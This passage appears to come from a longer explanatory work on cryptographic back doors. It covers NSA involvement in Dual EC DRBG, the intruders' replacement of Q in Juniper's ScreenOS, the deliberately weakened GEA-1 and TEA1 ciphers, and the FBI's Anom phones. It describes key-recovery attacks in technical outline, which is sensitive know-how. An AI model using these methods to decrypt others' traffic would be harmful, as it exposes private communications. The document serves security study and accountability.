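On 27 October, Kelsey emailed Johnson to ask where Q came from. Johnson answered that Q was essentially the public key for some random private key. That private key is *e* in the previous section's notation, and anyone who holds it can easily calculate *d*. Johnson added that Q could also be generated in the same way as the curve's standard starting point, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

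Bernstein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a legitimate reason for that instruction. The alternative would have made it much harder for the designers to know the private key, without reducing speed or security. But Johnson didn't give the NSA's reason in his email, and he was describing the agency's decision secondhand. Kelsey forwarded the reply to a NIST colleague within half an hour, but wrote in 2014 that he hadn't understood its significance at the time.

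NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves on its staff. In notes on a draft of the ANSI standard, Kelsey marked the passage on number-theoretic generators as "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from Johnson or "one of the NSA guys". The people best able to check the algorithm for NIST therefore worked for the NSA, which had supplied it.

### Two early discoveries of the attack

Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a Canadian company that specialised in elliptic-curve cryptography, took part in the ANSI discussions. In January 2005 Certicom filed a provisional patent application that named them as inventors and described the back door, including how someone with the secret number could recover the generator's state. The application also noted that web connections begin by exchanging unencrypted random values. It covered ways to use the back door, such as giving law enforcement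 access to keys, and ways to prevent it, such as deriving Q from a hash.

The two men apparently did not report the attack to ANSI. Brown wrote in 2014 that he had tried to make the possibility public "at first quietly", through the patent and a comment in a March 2006 paper. He had expected the later publicity to make ANSI and NIST withdraw the default points. The full patent application went online in July 2006, a month after NIST published its standard, but it attracted almost no attention until December 2013.

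The US patent office also sent the application to the Defense Department to ask whether it should be kept secret. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the NSA, which is part of that department, knew of the back door by April 2005. The department recommended against secrecy in February 2006. It may have had nothing to hide, but Certicom would also have learned from a secrecy order that it had found something important. The NSA made the same recommendation in April 2007, when secrecy could no longer have achieved anything.

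Niels Ferguson, one of the two Microsoft cryptographers who later went public, also found the attack. According to Kelsey, Ferguson reported it to ANSI in 2005. The NSA replied that it had generated P and Q "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to be eligible for validation. It said other users could reasonably generate their own points.

The committee did not see the attack as a real threat. Kelsey recalls that the obvious solution was to generate new points by a verifiable procedure and make those the standard, but at least one manufacturer had already built a product with the original points. NIST later gave a similar explanation to a panel of outside experts, whose findings appear in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. NIST said that the Defense Department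 was already using Dual EC and that a back door had seemed unlikely. Its staff admitted to the panel that they had asked whether the algorithm contained a trap door, when they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could contain one.

### The bias that NIST left in

In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, sent NIST a paper showing that Dual EC's output was not quite random, because the generator discards so few bits. On P-256, about 32,768 points fit each output, but the number typically varies by about 128 from one output to the next. Outputs with more matching points therefore turn up around 0.4% more often.

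Gjøsteen acknowledged that this had little practical effect. But the bias was much larger than it should be in a generator built on a hard mathematical problem, and Dual EC's supposed advantage was its extra assurance. That May, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko of Eindhoven University of Technology improved his attack, called the generator insecure, and saw no reason to use it even if it were repaired.

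The obvious fix was to discard more bits. Dropping 128 bits instead of 16 would have reduced the variation to about one part in 2^64 and closed the back door. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist on the outside panel, reports that the NSA said the change was unnecessary and that NIST accepted this claim. The standard offered only an optional workaround in an appendix.

Both papers arrived after NIST's deadline of 1 February 2006, but their lateness doesn't explain why the bias stayed in the standard. NIST acted on comments it received on 3 February and 31 March, the second from Johnson, and was still editing the standard in May.

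### The rule on validated products

NIST responded to the concern about P and Q by adding an appendix on how to generate other points verifiably, but the appendix advised against doing so, supposedly to avoid weak points. Another passage required any product seeking validation to use the official points, and the official test procedure covered only those.

This made the alternative nearly useless. Federal agencies could buy only validated encryption, so a manufacturer who generated safer points would have lost the customers NIST wrote the standard for. Kelsey knows of nobody who generated them.

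The rule is weaker evidence against the NSA than it may seem. It was already in ANSI's June 2004 draft, before the appendix existed, and nobody changed it when the option of using other points was added. Fixed points also make products easier to test. NIST may have overlooked the conflict, although the agency had said in its 2005 reply that other users should be free to choose.

### Why the warning of 2007 changed so little

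In November 2007, three months after Shumow and Ferguson's talk, the security specialist Bruce Schneier brought the attack to a wider audience in a Wired article, *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* (Schneier, 2007). He told readers not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. He pointed out that even if nobody had the secret number, anyone who solved one instance of the mathematical problem could break every product that used the same points.

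Elaine Barker, Kelsey's co-author on the standard, wrote to Schneier that NIST had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and so would not withdraw the algorithm. This was a poor test, because someone can know *d* without leaving evidence.

Validation of Dual EC continued, and the cr.yp.to blog's *NIST's cryptographic standardization process* (2014) counts 73 validation certificates for it between July 2008 and March 2014. GCN (2013), a trade publication for government technology staff, put the number at 66 in September 2013 and noted that only six offered no other generator. NIST told the outside panel that more than 50 validated products included Dual EC, but cautioned that they didn't necessarily use it much. A manufacturer could include all four generators and run one of the faster ones.

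Dual EC was therefore most dangerous where it was the default, such as in RSA Security's BSAFE, a library that other companies built into their own products. Matthew Green recalls in *The strange story of “Extended Random”* that RSA hadn't exactly hidden this, but nobody in the cryptographic community knew. The warning had reached cryptographers, who were the least likely to use Dual EC. Most of them had considered it dead since 2007 and had little reason to look for it. The companies that used BSAFE relied on RSA to choose a generator, and RSA could point to NIST's approval.

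### The RSA contract

A Reuters story from December 2013, *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (Menn, 2013), offered another explanation for the default. It reported that the NSA had arranged a secret $10 million contract with RSA. Two sources familiar with the contract said it made Dual EC the preferred method in BSAFE (quoted in Gruber, 2013). The $10 million was more than a third of what the relevant RSA division had earned in the previous year.

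RSA "categorically" denied entering into a secret contract to put a "known flawed" generator into its products, in a statement that Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, examined on its blog. RSA said it had worked openly with the NSA and had always aimed to strengthen security. This wording leaves open the possibility that RSA accepted money to make Dual EC the default without knowing it was flawed.

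That defence would be reasonable for the original decision but is much weaker for the years after 2007, when the possible back door was publicly known. RSA stopped shipping Dual EC as the default only in September 2013, after NIST advised against using it. At least nine speakers withdrew from RSA's annual security conference in protest. In his opening speech there in February 2014, RSA's executive chairman, Arthur Coviello, insisted that the press had left out details that cleared the company, according to ASIS International's *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014).

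No contract has become public, so claims about the payment's size and purpose rely on Reuters' unnamed sources. But researchers have confirmed by examining the software that BSAFE used Dual EC by default.

### The Snowden documents and the withdrawal

On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian reported on an NSA programme called the SIGINT Enabling Project. SIGINT, or signals intelligence, is the interception of communications. According to the leaked documents, the programme aimed, among other things, to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards for public-key technology. The agency claimed in one passage that the altered systems remained secure as far as consumers and other adversaries were concerned. This is the NOBUS claim, and a back door with a secret key would fit it.

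The Times also wrote that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the NSA had engineered the fatal weakness that the two Microsoft cryptographers found. It reported that the agency had written the standard, pushed it hard on the international group, and privately called the effort "a challenge in finesse". Bernstein and colleagues take this phrase to refer to the American intervention at ISO. The article did not name Dual EC, but no other algorithm fitted the description, and the Times named it a few days later.

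NIST reopened the standard for comment on 10 September and that month strongly recommended that people stop using Dual EC. It removed the generator from a new draft on 21 April 2014. Dark Reading, a security news site, reported that NIST cited its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. The final revision followed in June 2015, almost nine years after the original standard.

### Whether the NSA intended a back door

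Richard George, technical director of the NSA's defensive branch from 2003 to 2011, has given an innocent explanation. He said in a May 2014 talk that the agency had wanted Dual EC in the standard so that it could use the generator itself. He said he had expected nobody else to adopt something so ugly and slow, and had told the standards writers that others could use any parameters they liked. He also told Physics World (*Standards lab overlooked spy agency's cryptography 'back door', say scientists*) that the agency had never tried to put a back door in a NIST algorithm. In his account, P and Q were random and the NSA does not know how they are related.

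Some of the record supports him. The NSA did ask NIST to make existing devices eligible for validation, and NIST understood that the Defense Department was already using Dual EC. An agency that built a back door into its own equipment would risk an enemy stealing the key. Schneier also thought in 2007 that a trap door made little sense, because it was so obvious, and the generator so slow, that nobody would willingly choose the generator.

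But most of what happened wasn't necessary for the NSA to use Dual EC itself. Its own devices didn't need an ISO standard. Johnson also didn't need to keep quiet about a safer way to generate Q, since validated products could have kept the old points while everyone else received new ones. If Reuters' sources are right, the agency also paid to have the generator used by the same customers George assumed would avoid it. That payment would also answer Schneier's puzzle, because a slow algorithm can still spread if it is the default.

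George's statement about the points is also secondhand, since he said he "was told" that the NSA had made them with the same system it used to generate secret values for the US government. He worked on the defensive side of the agency and might not have known about an intelligence operation. Even if that system produced a random private key, someone could have kept a copy.

Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, came closer to an apology in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in early 2015. He called the agency's failure to drop support for Dual EC "regrettable" and wrote that it should have stopped supporting the algorithm as soon as researchers discovered the potential for a trap door. He added that the cost to the Defense Department of switching to another algorithm did not justify continuing. He did not concede that the agency had planted a trap door, and he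 rejected the charge that it had a broader plan to undermine internet encryption.

Green replied that the standards committee had known about the problem well before 2007. This is the main weakness in Wertheimer's account. The NSA had answered Ferguson's report in 2005, before NIST published its standard, and could still have supplied verifiable points then. Wertheimer's denial of a broader plan is also hard to reconcile with the leaked description of the SIGINT Enabling Project.

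The outside experts who reviewed NIST's conduct in 2014 reached different conclusions about whether the algorithm had been deliberately undermined. Felten considered it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a back door, but believed NIST had acted in good faith. Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear signs that either agency had deliberately undermined the algorithm, though he found no justification for keeping the origin of the constants secret. Donna Dodson, NIST's chief cybersecurity adviser, told Physics World that NIST still did not know whether the back door existed.

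The released documents establish that the NSA designed Dual EC, supplied its constants and blocked a safer way of making them. The leaks show that the agency also had a programme to weaken commercial encryption, and the Times read the memos as showing that this standard was one of its targets. This evidence strongly suggests, but does not prove, that the agency kept the secret number. The innocent explanation accounts for the NSA's wish to use the generator, but not for its efforts to spread it or its resistance to making it safe. Direct proof would require *d* itself or a record of someone using it, and nobody has ever made *d* public.

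## How intruders took over the generator in Juniper's firewalls

In 2012 intruders broke into Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, and replaced the point Q in its version of Dual EC with one of their own. Juniper unknowingly shipped the altered software for more than three years. The intruders presumably knew the secret number *d* for their new point, which would have let them read customers' encrypted traffic. They had to change very little because Juniper's own design had been sending out the generator's raw output since 2008.

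### What Juniper shipped in 2008

The affected products were NetScreen firewalls, which control the traffic entering and leaving an organisation's network. They also ran virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic crossing the internet, for example between two offices. According to Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021), Juniper bought NetScreen for $4 billion in 2004. The customers included major banks, nine of the ten largest telecommunications companies and the US Defense Department.

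Juniper added Dual EC to the firewalls' operating system, ScreenOS, in version 6.2 of October 2008, a year after Shumow and Ferguson's warning. It explained this publicly only in October 2013, after NIST had advised against using the generator. Juniper said then that customers were protected because ScreenOS used a Q that Juniper had generated itself, and because Dual EC only fed an older generator, X9.31, which produced the numbers that the rest of the software used.

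Either protection alone could have prevented the attack. If Juniper had generated Q so that nobody knew *d*, nobody could have carried out the attack. X9.31 would have hidden Dual EC's raw output, which the attack requires, by passing it through an ordinary cipher. But Juniper has never shown how it generated Q, and X9.31 never ran.

### The generator that never ran

Outside researchers discovered this by taking the software apart after Juniper disclosed the break-in. A team that included several members of the 2014 study of web connections did the fullest analysis. They had no access to Juniper's source code, so they reconstructed it from dozens of released versions of ScreenOS. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2016) reports the results, and *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) gives a revised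 account.

ScreenOS 6.2 produced random numbers 32 bytes at a time. Juniper's programmers apparently meant each request to work like this:

1. Set a counter to 0.
2. Get 32 bytes from Dual EC and use them as the seed and key for X9.31.
3. Run X9.31 repeatedly, adding 8 bytes to the output and 8 to the counter each time, until the counter reaches 32.

However, the code for step 2 used the same counter as step 3 and left it at 32, so step 3 never ran. Both steps also used the same block of memory, so the rest of the software read the 32 raw bytes from Dual EC instead of the output of X9.31.

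In version 6.1, no other part of the program could change the counter, and X9.31 was refreshed only once every 10,000 requests. Version 6.2 refreshed it on every request. If Juniper had kept the earlier interval, the fault would have exposed raw Dual EC output only once in 10,000 requests.

The mistake was hard to see because the main routine looks correct on its own. Several experienced researchers missed it, even though they knew the routine probably contained a bug, until Willem Pinckaers pointed it out on Twitter. The laboratory that tested ScreenOS for validation also missed it, and ScreenOS passed as a product that used X9.31. Juniper's application listed several other approved algorithms but did not mention Dual EC. Members of Congress later asked the company why, in a letter that cyberwar.nl's *U.S. Senators and Members of Congress probe Juniper Networks* (2020) reproduces.

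### From a nonce to a VPN session

In a VPN connection, each device sends the other an unencrypted random number called a nonce, and the generator's raw output was visible in it. As in a web connection, the devices agree on a key by exchanging public values, each calculated from a secret number.

ScreenOS 6.1 sent 20-byte nonces, the most common length among VPN devices. Even if those bytes had come from Dual EC, an attacker who knew *d* would have had to guess the other 12 bytes of the point's *x*-coordinate, and 2^96 possibilities are far too many to try. Version 6.2 lengthened the nonce to 32 bytes, which can hold a complete block of Dual EC output and two bytes of the next. The attacker then has to guess only the usual 16 bits, and checking the guesses against the two extra bytes usually leaves one to three candidates for the generator's state. The researchers know of no security benefit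 from nonces longer than 20 bytes.

The attack also works only if the device generates the nonce before the secret number, because an attacker who has recovered the generator's state from the nonce can run the generator forward but not backward. Version 6.2 prepared both kinds of number in advance, kept them in queues and always filled the nonce queue first. The code that opens a connection appears to generate the secret number first, since it writes the public value into its message before the nonce.

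In the simplest case the researchers describe, the device starts by queuing the generator's outputs 1 to 4 as nonces and outputs 5 and 6 as secret numbers. The first connection uses output 1 as its nonce and output 5 as its secret number. The device then adds output 7 to the nonce queue and output 8 to the secret-number queue, and the next connection uses outputs 2 and 6. For each connection, the generator produces the nonce before the secret number.

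A passive listener who knows *d* can therefore read a VPN session from that session's traffic alone. The attack works as it does on a web connection, except that the first key decrypts only the rest of the connection's set-up. The listener then uses the decrypted set-up to work out the keys for the traffic.

Without the nonce queue, the listener would have needed a nonce from an earlier connection. The listener could easily collect one by tapping the line next to the firewall, but might see only a single remote user's connection when tapping that user's line.

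The attack on a single session doesn't always work. A rapid series of connections can empty the queues, and the device then generates the secret number before the nonce. A firewall that offers several types of key exchange may also hold old secret numbers for the types that people rarely use. In the older version of the VPN protocol, devices that share a password mix it into the key, so the attacker must also guess the password. The newer version doesn't do this, which makes it easier to attack.

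### The test on a real firewall

The researchers bought a Juniper firewall, generated a Q whose *d* they knew and put it into the device's software. They also had to change the expected answer in a built-in self-test and correct a checksum, a number used to detect accidental damage to a file. The device required a valid signature on new software only if a certificate was installed, and theirs had none.

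They then set up VPNs in three configurations, recorded a connection to each, and decrypted each connection using only the data recorded from it. One configuration's key depended on a password, which they already knew but a real attacker would have had to guess.

The test showed that ScreenOS was vulnerable to anyone who knew *d* for its Q, but it could not show whether anyone knew *d* for the Q that Juniper had shipped in 2008.

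### The replaced Q

The intruders replaced Q and updated the self-test to match before Juniper released new versions of ScreenOS in August and September 2012. Nobody without *d* could have told the new output from the old, so no test of the random numbers would have revealed the change. The change also made Juniper's public statement of October 2013 false in another respect, because the company said that ScreenOS used Juniper's own Q when the versions it was shipping contained the intruders' Q.

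On 17 December 2015, Juniper said it had found "unauthorized code" during an internal review and urged customers to install repaired versions with the highest priority (Worrall, 2015, *Important Announcement about ScreenOS®*). Besides altering Q, someone had added a master password that gave full control of a firewall. Checkoway and colleagues date the password to April 2013 or earlier, though they caution that their sources for release dates don't quite agree. Bloomberg puts it in 2014.

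Juniper warned that customers had no way to find out whether anyone had decrypted their VPN traffic. Its first repair restored the original Q. This shut out the intruders, but anyone who knew *d* for the original Q could still have used the attack. In January 2016, after the press covered the researchers' results, Juniper promised to remove Dual EC from ScreenOS.

It may no longer be safe to assume that nobody can calculate *d* from P and Q. Constantin (2026) reports in *Prince* that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda took new NSA guidance in December 2026 as a sign that 256-bit elliptic curves may be broken. If they are, someone with the method could calculate *d* for either of Juniper's points and use it to decrypt old recordings.

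### Who asked for Dual EC

Bloomberg offered an explanation in September 2021, citing an unnamed former senior US intelligence official and three unnamed Juniper employees. They said the Defense Department had made Dual EC a condition for certain future military and intelligence contracts by 2008. Department officials visited Juniper at least once a year to go over planned changes to NetScreen products. Some engineers worried about the possible back door, but the company agreed in order to keep a large customer. NIST's approval of the algorithm made it easier to agree. The department declined to discuss its relationship with Juniper.

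This account explains why Juniper used Dual EC but not why it used its own Q. If the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, wanted to read the traffic of Juniper's customers, a Q that Juniper had generated itself would have prevented that. Juniper's engineers may have added their own Q and X9.31 as precautions, and a programming mistake may then have disabled X9.31. Or someone may have given Juniper a Q whose *d* they knew. No public evidence rules out either possibility.

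The other changes of 2008 don't settle the matter. In a draft of the 2016 study, Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues found that Dual EC took about 125 times as long to run as X9.31, so there was good reason to generate numbers in advance. X9.31 needs exactly 32 bytes for its seed and key, which may be why Juniper's programmers switched to 32 bytes elsewhere too. The shared counter is harder to explain, since the earlier version had worked properly, and the draft calls this flaw "particularly perplexing". Still, programmers do make such mistakes. The researchers believe that only Juniper's internal records and its engineers' memories could show how the design came about.

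Bloomberg also cites a 2011 document from the Snowden leak, according to which Britain's GCHQ had secret ways into at least 13 models of NetScreen firewall, with the NSA's knowledge. The document confirms that intelligence agencies were interested in these products, but not that they used Dual EC to get in.

### Who changed Q

Bloomberg attributes the change to APT5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. Its sources are two unnamed people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document that it reviewed. In this account, Juniper noticed a break-in in 2012 and found that the hackers had stolen a file of ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer. The company thought they were after trade secrets and did not realise that they had soon returned, reached the server where it prepared new versions of ScreenOS and altered the code. Juniper reported the break-in to the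 FBI and the Defense Department but played down its importance because it had misunderstood what happened.

In an October 2020 Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, two people familiar with the case also said that investigators blamed the Chinese government. A source told CyberScoop the same thing the following January, in *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*. The sources may overlap, and none of the reports includes the technical evidence. China's foreign ministry told both Reuters and Bloomberg that such accusations need conclusive evidence. Juniper has publicly blamed a government's hackers without naming the country.

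It isn't known whether the intruders read anyone's traffic. No victim other than Juniper had come to light by the time of Bloomberg's report.

### The questions from Congress

On 10 June 2020, three senators and 13 House members wrote to Juniper, according to *Wyden, Lee, Booker and 13 House Members Question Juniper Networks*, from Sen. Ron Wyden's office. They asked why the company had added Dual EC, who had generated its Q, why the company had lengthened the nonces and what its investigation had found.

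In its reply of 17 July, signed by its general counsel, Juniper answered few of these questions. Juniper Networks (2020) said that a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" had gained the ability to change ScreenOS's source code, and that the company had followed NIST's standards in using Dual EC. The company did not explain where Q came from, and it insisted that the intrusion was "neither caused nor aided" by Dual EC. Matthew Green, who worked on the forensic study, told CyberScoop that this was technically true, since the hackers hadn't used Dual EC to break in. But once inside, they had apparently altered it so they could spy on customers.

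Beyond what that letter contains, Juniper told the lawmakers that it had added Dual EC "at the request of a customer", according to a later letter to the NSA summarised in *Lynch Joins Letter Questioning NSA Response Following Supply Chain Hacks*, from the Office of Rep. Stephen Lynch. The company refused to name the customer or say whether it was a government agency. SecurityWeek's *Lawmakers Ask NSA About Its Role in Juniper Backdoor Discovered in 2015* says that, according to Juniper, nobody involved in the decision still worked there. Reuters reported that the company had never investigated why it installed Dual EC, although it had told a security researcher in 2016 that the algorithm was a "customer requirement". These answers are consistent with Bloomberg's later account of the Defense Department's demand, but they don't confirm it.

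Juniper also confirmed that the 2012 change could have let someone decrypt customers' data, according to FCW's *Lawmakers press NSA for answers about Juniper hack from 2015* (2021). Ten members of Congress therefore wrote to the NSA on 28 January 2021 and set a deadline of 26 February for a reply. They asked whether the agency had known of a back door when it submitted Dual EC to NIST, and whether it had asked Juniper to use the algorithm, different values of P and Q, or Extended Random.

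At an unclassified briefing in 2018, the NSA told Wyden's staff that it had written a "lessons learned" report on Dual EC. When his office asked for a copy, the agency said it could not find the document. Three former senior intelligence officials told Reuters that, before seeking a back door, the NSA must now weigh the possible harm and arrange for some warning if an adversary takes over the back door. Wyden's aides said the agency would not give them even the gist of its new rules. In 2021, Wyden told Bloomberg that the agency had also refused to answer his questions about its role in the Juniper case.

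## Weakened radio ciphers and the FBI's Anom phones

In the 1990s the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) issued secret ciphers for mobile phones and police radios. Outside researchers later found that some of them gave far less protection than their key lengths implied, almost certainly by design. In the Anom operation, the FBI instead secretly ran an encrypted-phone service for criminals until June 2021, and the app itself gave the police copies of users' messages.

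### GEA-1: a 64-bit key with 40 bits of security

GPRS, a standard for mobile data, gave many people their first internet connection on a phone in the early 2000s. A cipher called GEA-1 protected the traffic between the phone and the base station. ETSI's Security Algorithms Group of Experts (SAGE) designed it in 1998, and ETSI kept the design secret. An anonymous source eventually gave the design to Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, who published the first attack on it in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021).

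GEA-1 scrambles its 64-bit key together with some public values to make a 64-bit secret seed. The seed then sets the starting contents of three shift registers, A, B and C, with 31, 32 and 33 cells. The cipher combines their outputs to encrypt the message. Each register on its own can start in any state, as it should. But the seed's 64 bits of information split neatly into three parts:

- 32 bits affect only A and C.
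- 24 bits affect only B.
- 8 bits affect all three.

An attacker can therefore deal with B separately. B depends on only 32 bits, so the attacker calculates its output for all 2^32 possibilities and stores the results in a table. A and C together depend on 40 bits. For each of their 2^40 possibilities, the attacker works out what B must have produced to give the observed output, and looks for it in the table. The attack needs 65 known bits of the cipher's output, which an eavesdropper can get from the predictable headers of internet traffic. On four 64-core processors, the researchers built the table in 30 minutes and then recovered each seed in about 25 minutes. The key is easy to calculate from the seed.

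A 40-bit search is about 17 million (2^24) times as fast as a 64-bit search. The researchers' 40-bit search took 25 minutes, and at the same speed a 64-bit search would have taken about 800 years. Anyone who learned GEA-1's design could use this shortcut, unlike the 24-bit shortcut in Lotus Notes, which only the NSA could use.

To test whether the flaw could be accidental, the researchers replaced the feedback rules of A and C with randomly chosen ones a million times. In 998,027 cases, the two registers lost fewer than 5 of their possible 64 bits, and the largest loss was 9 bits, compared with 24 in GEA-1. This is strong evidence that someone chose the rules to produce the weakness, though it doesn't show who asked for it.

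ETSI's report on the design suggests a motive. It required the cipher to be "generally exportable" and as strong as that condition allowed, but it gave no maximum key length. A French decree of 1998 allowed people to use and import encryption without authorisation if an attacker could break it in 2^40 trials. GEA-1 matches that limit exactly, but the exemption did not cover exports, and the same decree separately exempted ordinary mobile phones. Export rules in general are therefore a more convincing explanation than this decree. They also fit the case of ETSI's next cipher, GEA-2, which followed about a year later, after governments had relaxed their controls. The researchers found no similar hidden weakness in it.

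ETSI banned GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, but Beierle and colleagues found it in all six models they tested, which were released between 2016 and 2018. Operators hardly used it by then, but an attacker with a fake base station could make a phone switch to GEA-1 and then recover the key from an earlier session, even one that had used a stronger cipher. The industry added a certification test in January 2021 to check that new phones no longer support GEA-1. ETSI also decided to remove GEA-2 from future phones, according to Ruhr University Bochum (2021).

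### TEA1: an 80-bit key with 32 bits of security

Terrestrial Trunked Radio (TETRA) is a 1995 ETSI standard for professional radios. Police forces in most of the world outside the United States use it, as do armies, railways, pipelines and power companies. It originally had four ciphers, all with 80-bit keys. TEA2 was for European emergency services and TEA3 for approved services elsewhere. TEA1 and TEA4 were for general use, but TEA4 never caught on. Only manufacturers and others who signed a strict non-disclosure agreement could see how the ciphers worked.

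*All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) describes how three researchers at Midnight Blue, a Dutch security firm, extracted the ciphers from a Motorola radio. The radio kept the ciphers in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the processor that even the radio's owner cannot read. The researchers first took control of the rest of the radio, then removed selected data from the processor's fast memory and measured how much this slowed decryption inside the sealed area. The tiny delays revealed the key that protected the cipher code.

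TEA1 first compresses its 80-bit key to 32 bits, and the encryption depends only on those 32. A single graphics card tried all 4.3 billion possibilities in 52 seconds. At that speed, trying every 80-bit key would take about 460 million years. The attacker only has to listen, so the victim cannot detect the attack, which also works on old recordings. Midnight Blue has no hard evidence that anyone has used it, but points out that this means little because nobody could have noticed.

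The flaw was also visible to every manufacturer with the specification, though users did not know about it. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had obtained TEA1 from an anonymous source and spotted the same problem, but did not intend to publish it, according to Meijer and colleagues. The non-disclosure agreements therefore kept customers uninformed but would not have stopped a determined intelligence service from stealing the specification or taking a radio apart.

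### ETSI's explanation

In Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired ETSI's TETRA committee, attributed the short key to export controls, which he said would have blocked a cipher with 80 bits of real strength. SAGE, some of whose members worked for governments, had designed the ciphers, and the TETRA group learned of the reduction only when it received the finished algorithm. According to Crypto Museum, the Dutch company Philips Crypto developed TEA1 for SAGE in 1996 and 1997. One of the developers also said that the reduction was a condition for export approval.

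These accounts make the motive credible, but export rules limited only the cipher's strength. The rules don't explain why customers had to believe the key gave 80 bits of protection. When the interviewer put this to Murgatroyd, he replied that it "is an 80-bit long key". He said ETSI had not published the true strength because the algorithms were private. An ETSI spokeswoman added that manufacturers knew about the reduction and could have advised their customers. Murgatroyd conceded that customers would find it difficult to judge a secret cipher themselves.

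The export rules may not explain TEA1's 32 bits either. According to the programme entry for Midnight Blue's later talk, 38C3's *TETRA Algorithm set B* (2024), freely exportable ciphers could have up to 40 bits at the time. TEA1 has 8 fewer, which makes a search of its keys 256 times as fast. Murgatroyd thought 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. Midnight Blue answered by running the attack on a consumer laptop from 1998.

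TEA1's weakness was a back door, even if the designers only wanted an export licence, because it was deliberate, users did not know about it, and anyone who did could read their messages. ETSI also objected to the term "back door". Its spokeswoman, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios*, said that ETSI had specified the standards together with national security agencies.

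The interview also shows how hard it was for ETSI to give independent reassurance. Midnight Blue had noticed that a substitution table in TEA3 contained one value twice, contrary to normal practice. Murgatroyd asked British government cryptographers, who told him that this did not weaken the cipher. The interviewer objected that they would say so either way. Gregor Leander, one of the cryptographers who broke GEA-1, then examined the table for her. He called it very poorly done but could not find a way to exploit it. His answer agreed with the government's but was more useful to a sceptical customer, because he had no part in producing or exploiting the radios.

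### Publication, and a weak version of the remedy

ETSI had introduced three replacement ciphers in 2022 and planned to keep them secret too, as governments strongly recommended. After Midnight Blue's disclosures, the TETRA committee, including government representatives, agreed in October 2023 to publish all the old and new ciphers (ETSI, 2023). TEA7, the successor to TEA1, takes a 192-bit key but provides only 56 bits of security. This time the reduction is public, so buyers can take it into account.

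Critical Comms' *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released* reports that ETSI recommended existing TEA1 users add end-to-end encryption, a second layer that only the recipient can decrypt. Intelligence agencies and special forces are among those who buy it. Midnight Blue then reverse-engineered a popular version made by the radio manufacturer Sepura. Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that one variant of this version reduced a 128-bit key to 56 bits. Other variants keep the full key, so customers need to find out which one they bought.

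Heise online's *Digital public authority radio* says the reduction was apparently meant to satisfy export controls and that customers were not clearly told about it. ETSI replied that the end-to-end system was not part of its standard. An industry association had produced it, and Murgatroyd said suppliers and customers chose the algorithm and key length between themselves. This is a fair point about formal responsibility, but customers still depended on another secret design they could not check.

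Midnight Blue also found that some networks run TEA1 alongside a stronger cipher to reduce the risk. Both ciphers use the same network key, so an attacker can recover the key through TEA1 and then read the traffic that the stronger cipher protects. To prevent this, operators have to switch TEA1 off completely and replace all the keys.

| Cipher | Key length | Effective strength | Speed-up for an attacker | How the public found out |
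|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEA-1 | 64 bits | 40 bits | 17 million times | Outside analysis, 2021 |
| TEA1 | 80 bits | 32 bits | 280 trillion times | Outside analysis, 2023 |
| Weak end-to-end variant | 128 bits | 56 bits | 5 × 10^21 times | Outside analysis, 2025 |
| TEA7 | 192 bits | 56 bits | 9 × 10^40 times | Public statement |

The speed-ups compare each cipher with an ideal one of the same key length, so they do not rank the ciphers by safety. TEA7 has the largest speed-up in the table, but it is 17 million times as hard to search as TEA1.

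### How Anom worked

The FBI took control of Anom while its developers were still writing the software. According to iTnews' *High Court upholds retrospective legal fix for AN0M surveillance sting*, the app contained a back door that forwarded copies of users' messages to American and Australian police. The encryption between users could therefore be sound, because the police did not have to break it. Unlike nearly all of Crypto AG's machines, Anom sent extra data with each message.

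The copies reached many of the investigators indirectly. Lithuanian authorities had a court in Vilnius approve the surveillance and supplied the data to the FBI. The FBI then shared messages with Germany through mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which countries give each other evidence. Lithuania's role was secret at first, so German courts had to rule on the messages knowing only that they came from an unnamed member of the European Union.

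At its height, Anom had more than 11,000 users worldwide, 1,650 of them in Australia, according to iTnews. Balani's *AN0M in the High Court* gives a lower figure of 921 phones distributed in Australia between October 2018 and June 2021. The figures may differ because one counts users and the other counts devices. The Australian Federal Police collected about 28 million messages. iTnews also reports more than 390 arrests, which probably refers to Australia alone.

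### The German rulings

Anom had a much narrower set of targets than Crypto AG, whose targets included allied governments. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) relied on this narrowness when it ruled on 9 January 2025 that courts could use the chats as evidence. According to the police union BDK, which quotes the ruling, the court reasoned that the phones were expensive and that sellers offered them only in criminal circles, as "designed by criminals for criminals", so buying one was enough to create a suspicion of serious organised crime. BGH's *ANOM-Chatdaten zur Aufklärung schwerer Straftaten verwertbar* (2025) records that a lower court had sentenced the drug dealer in the case to seven and a half years for 35 offences.

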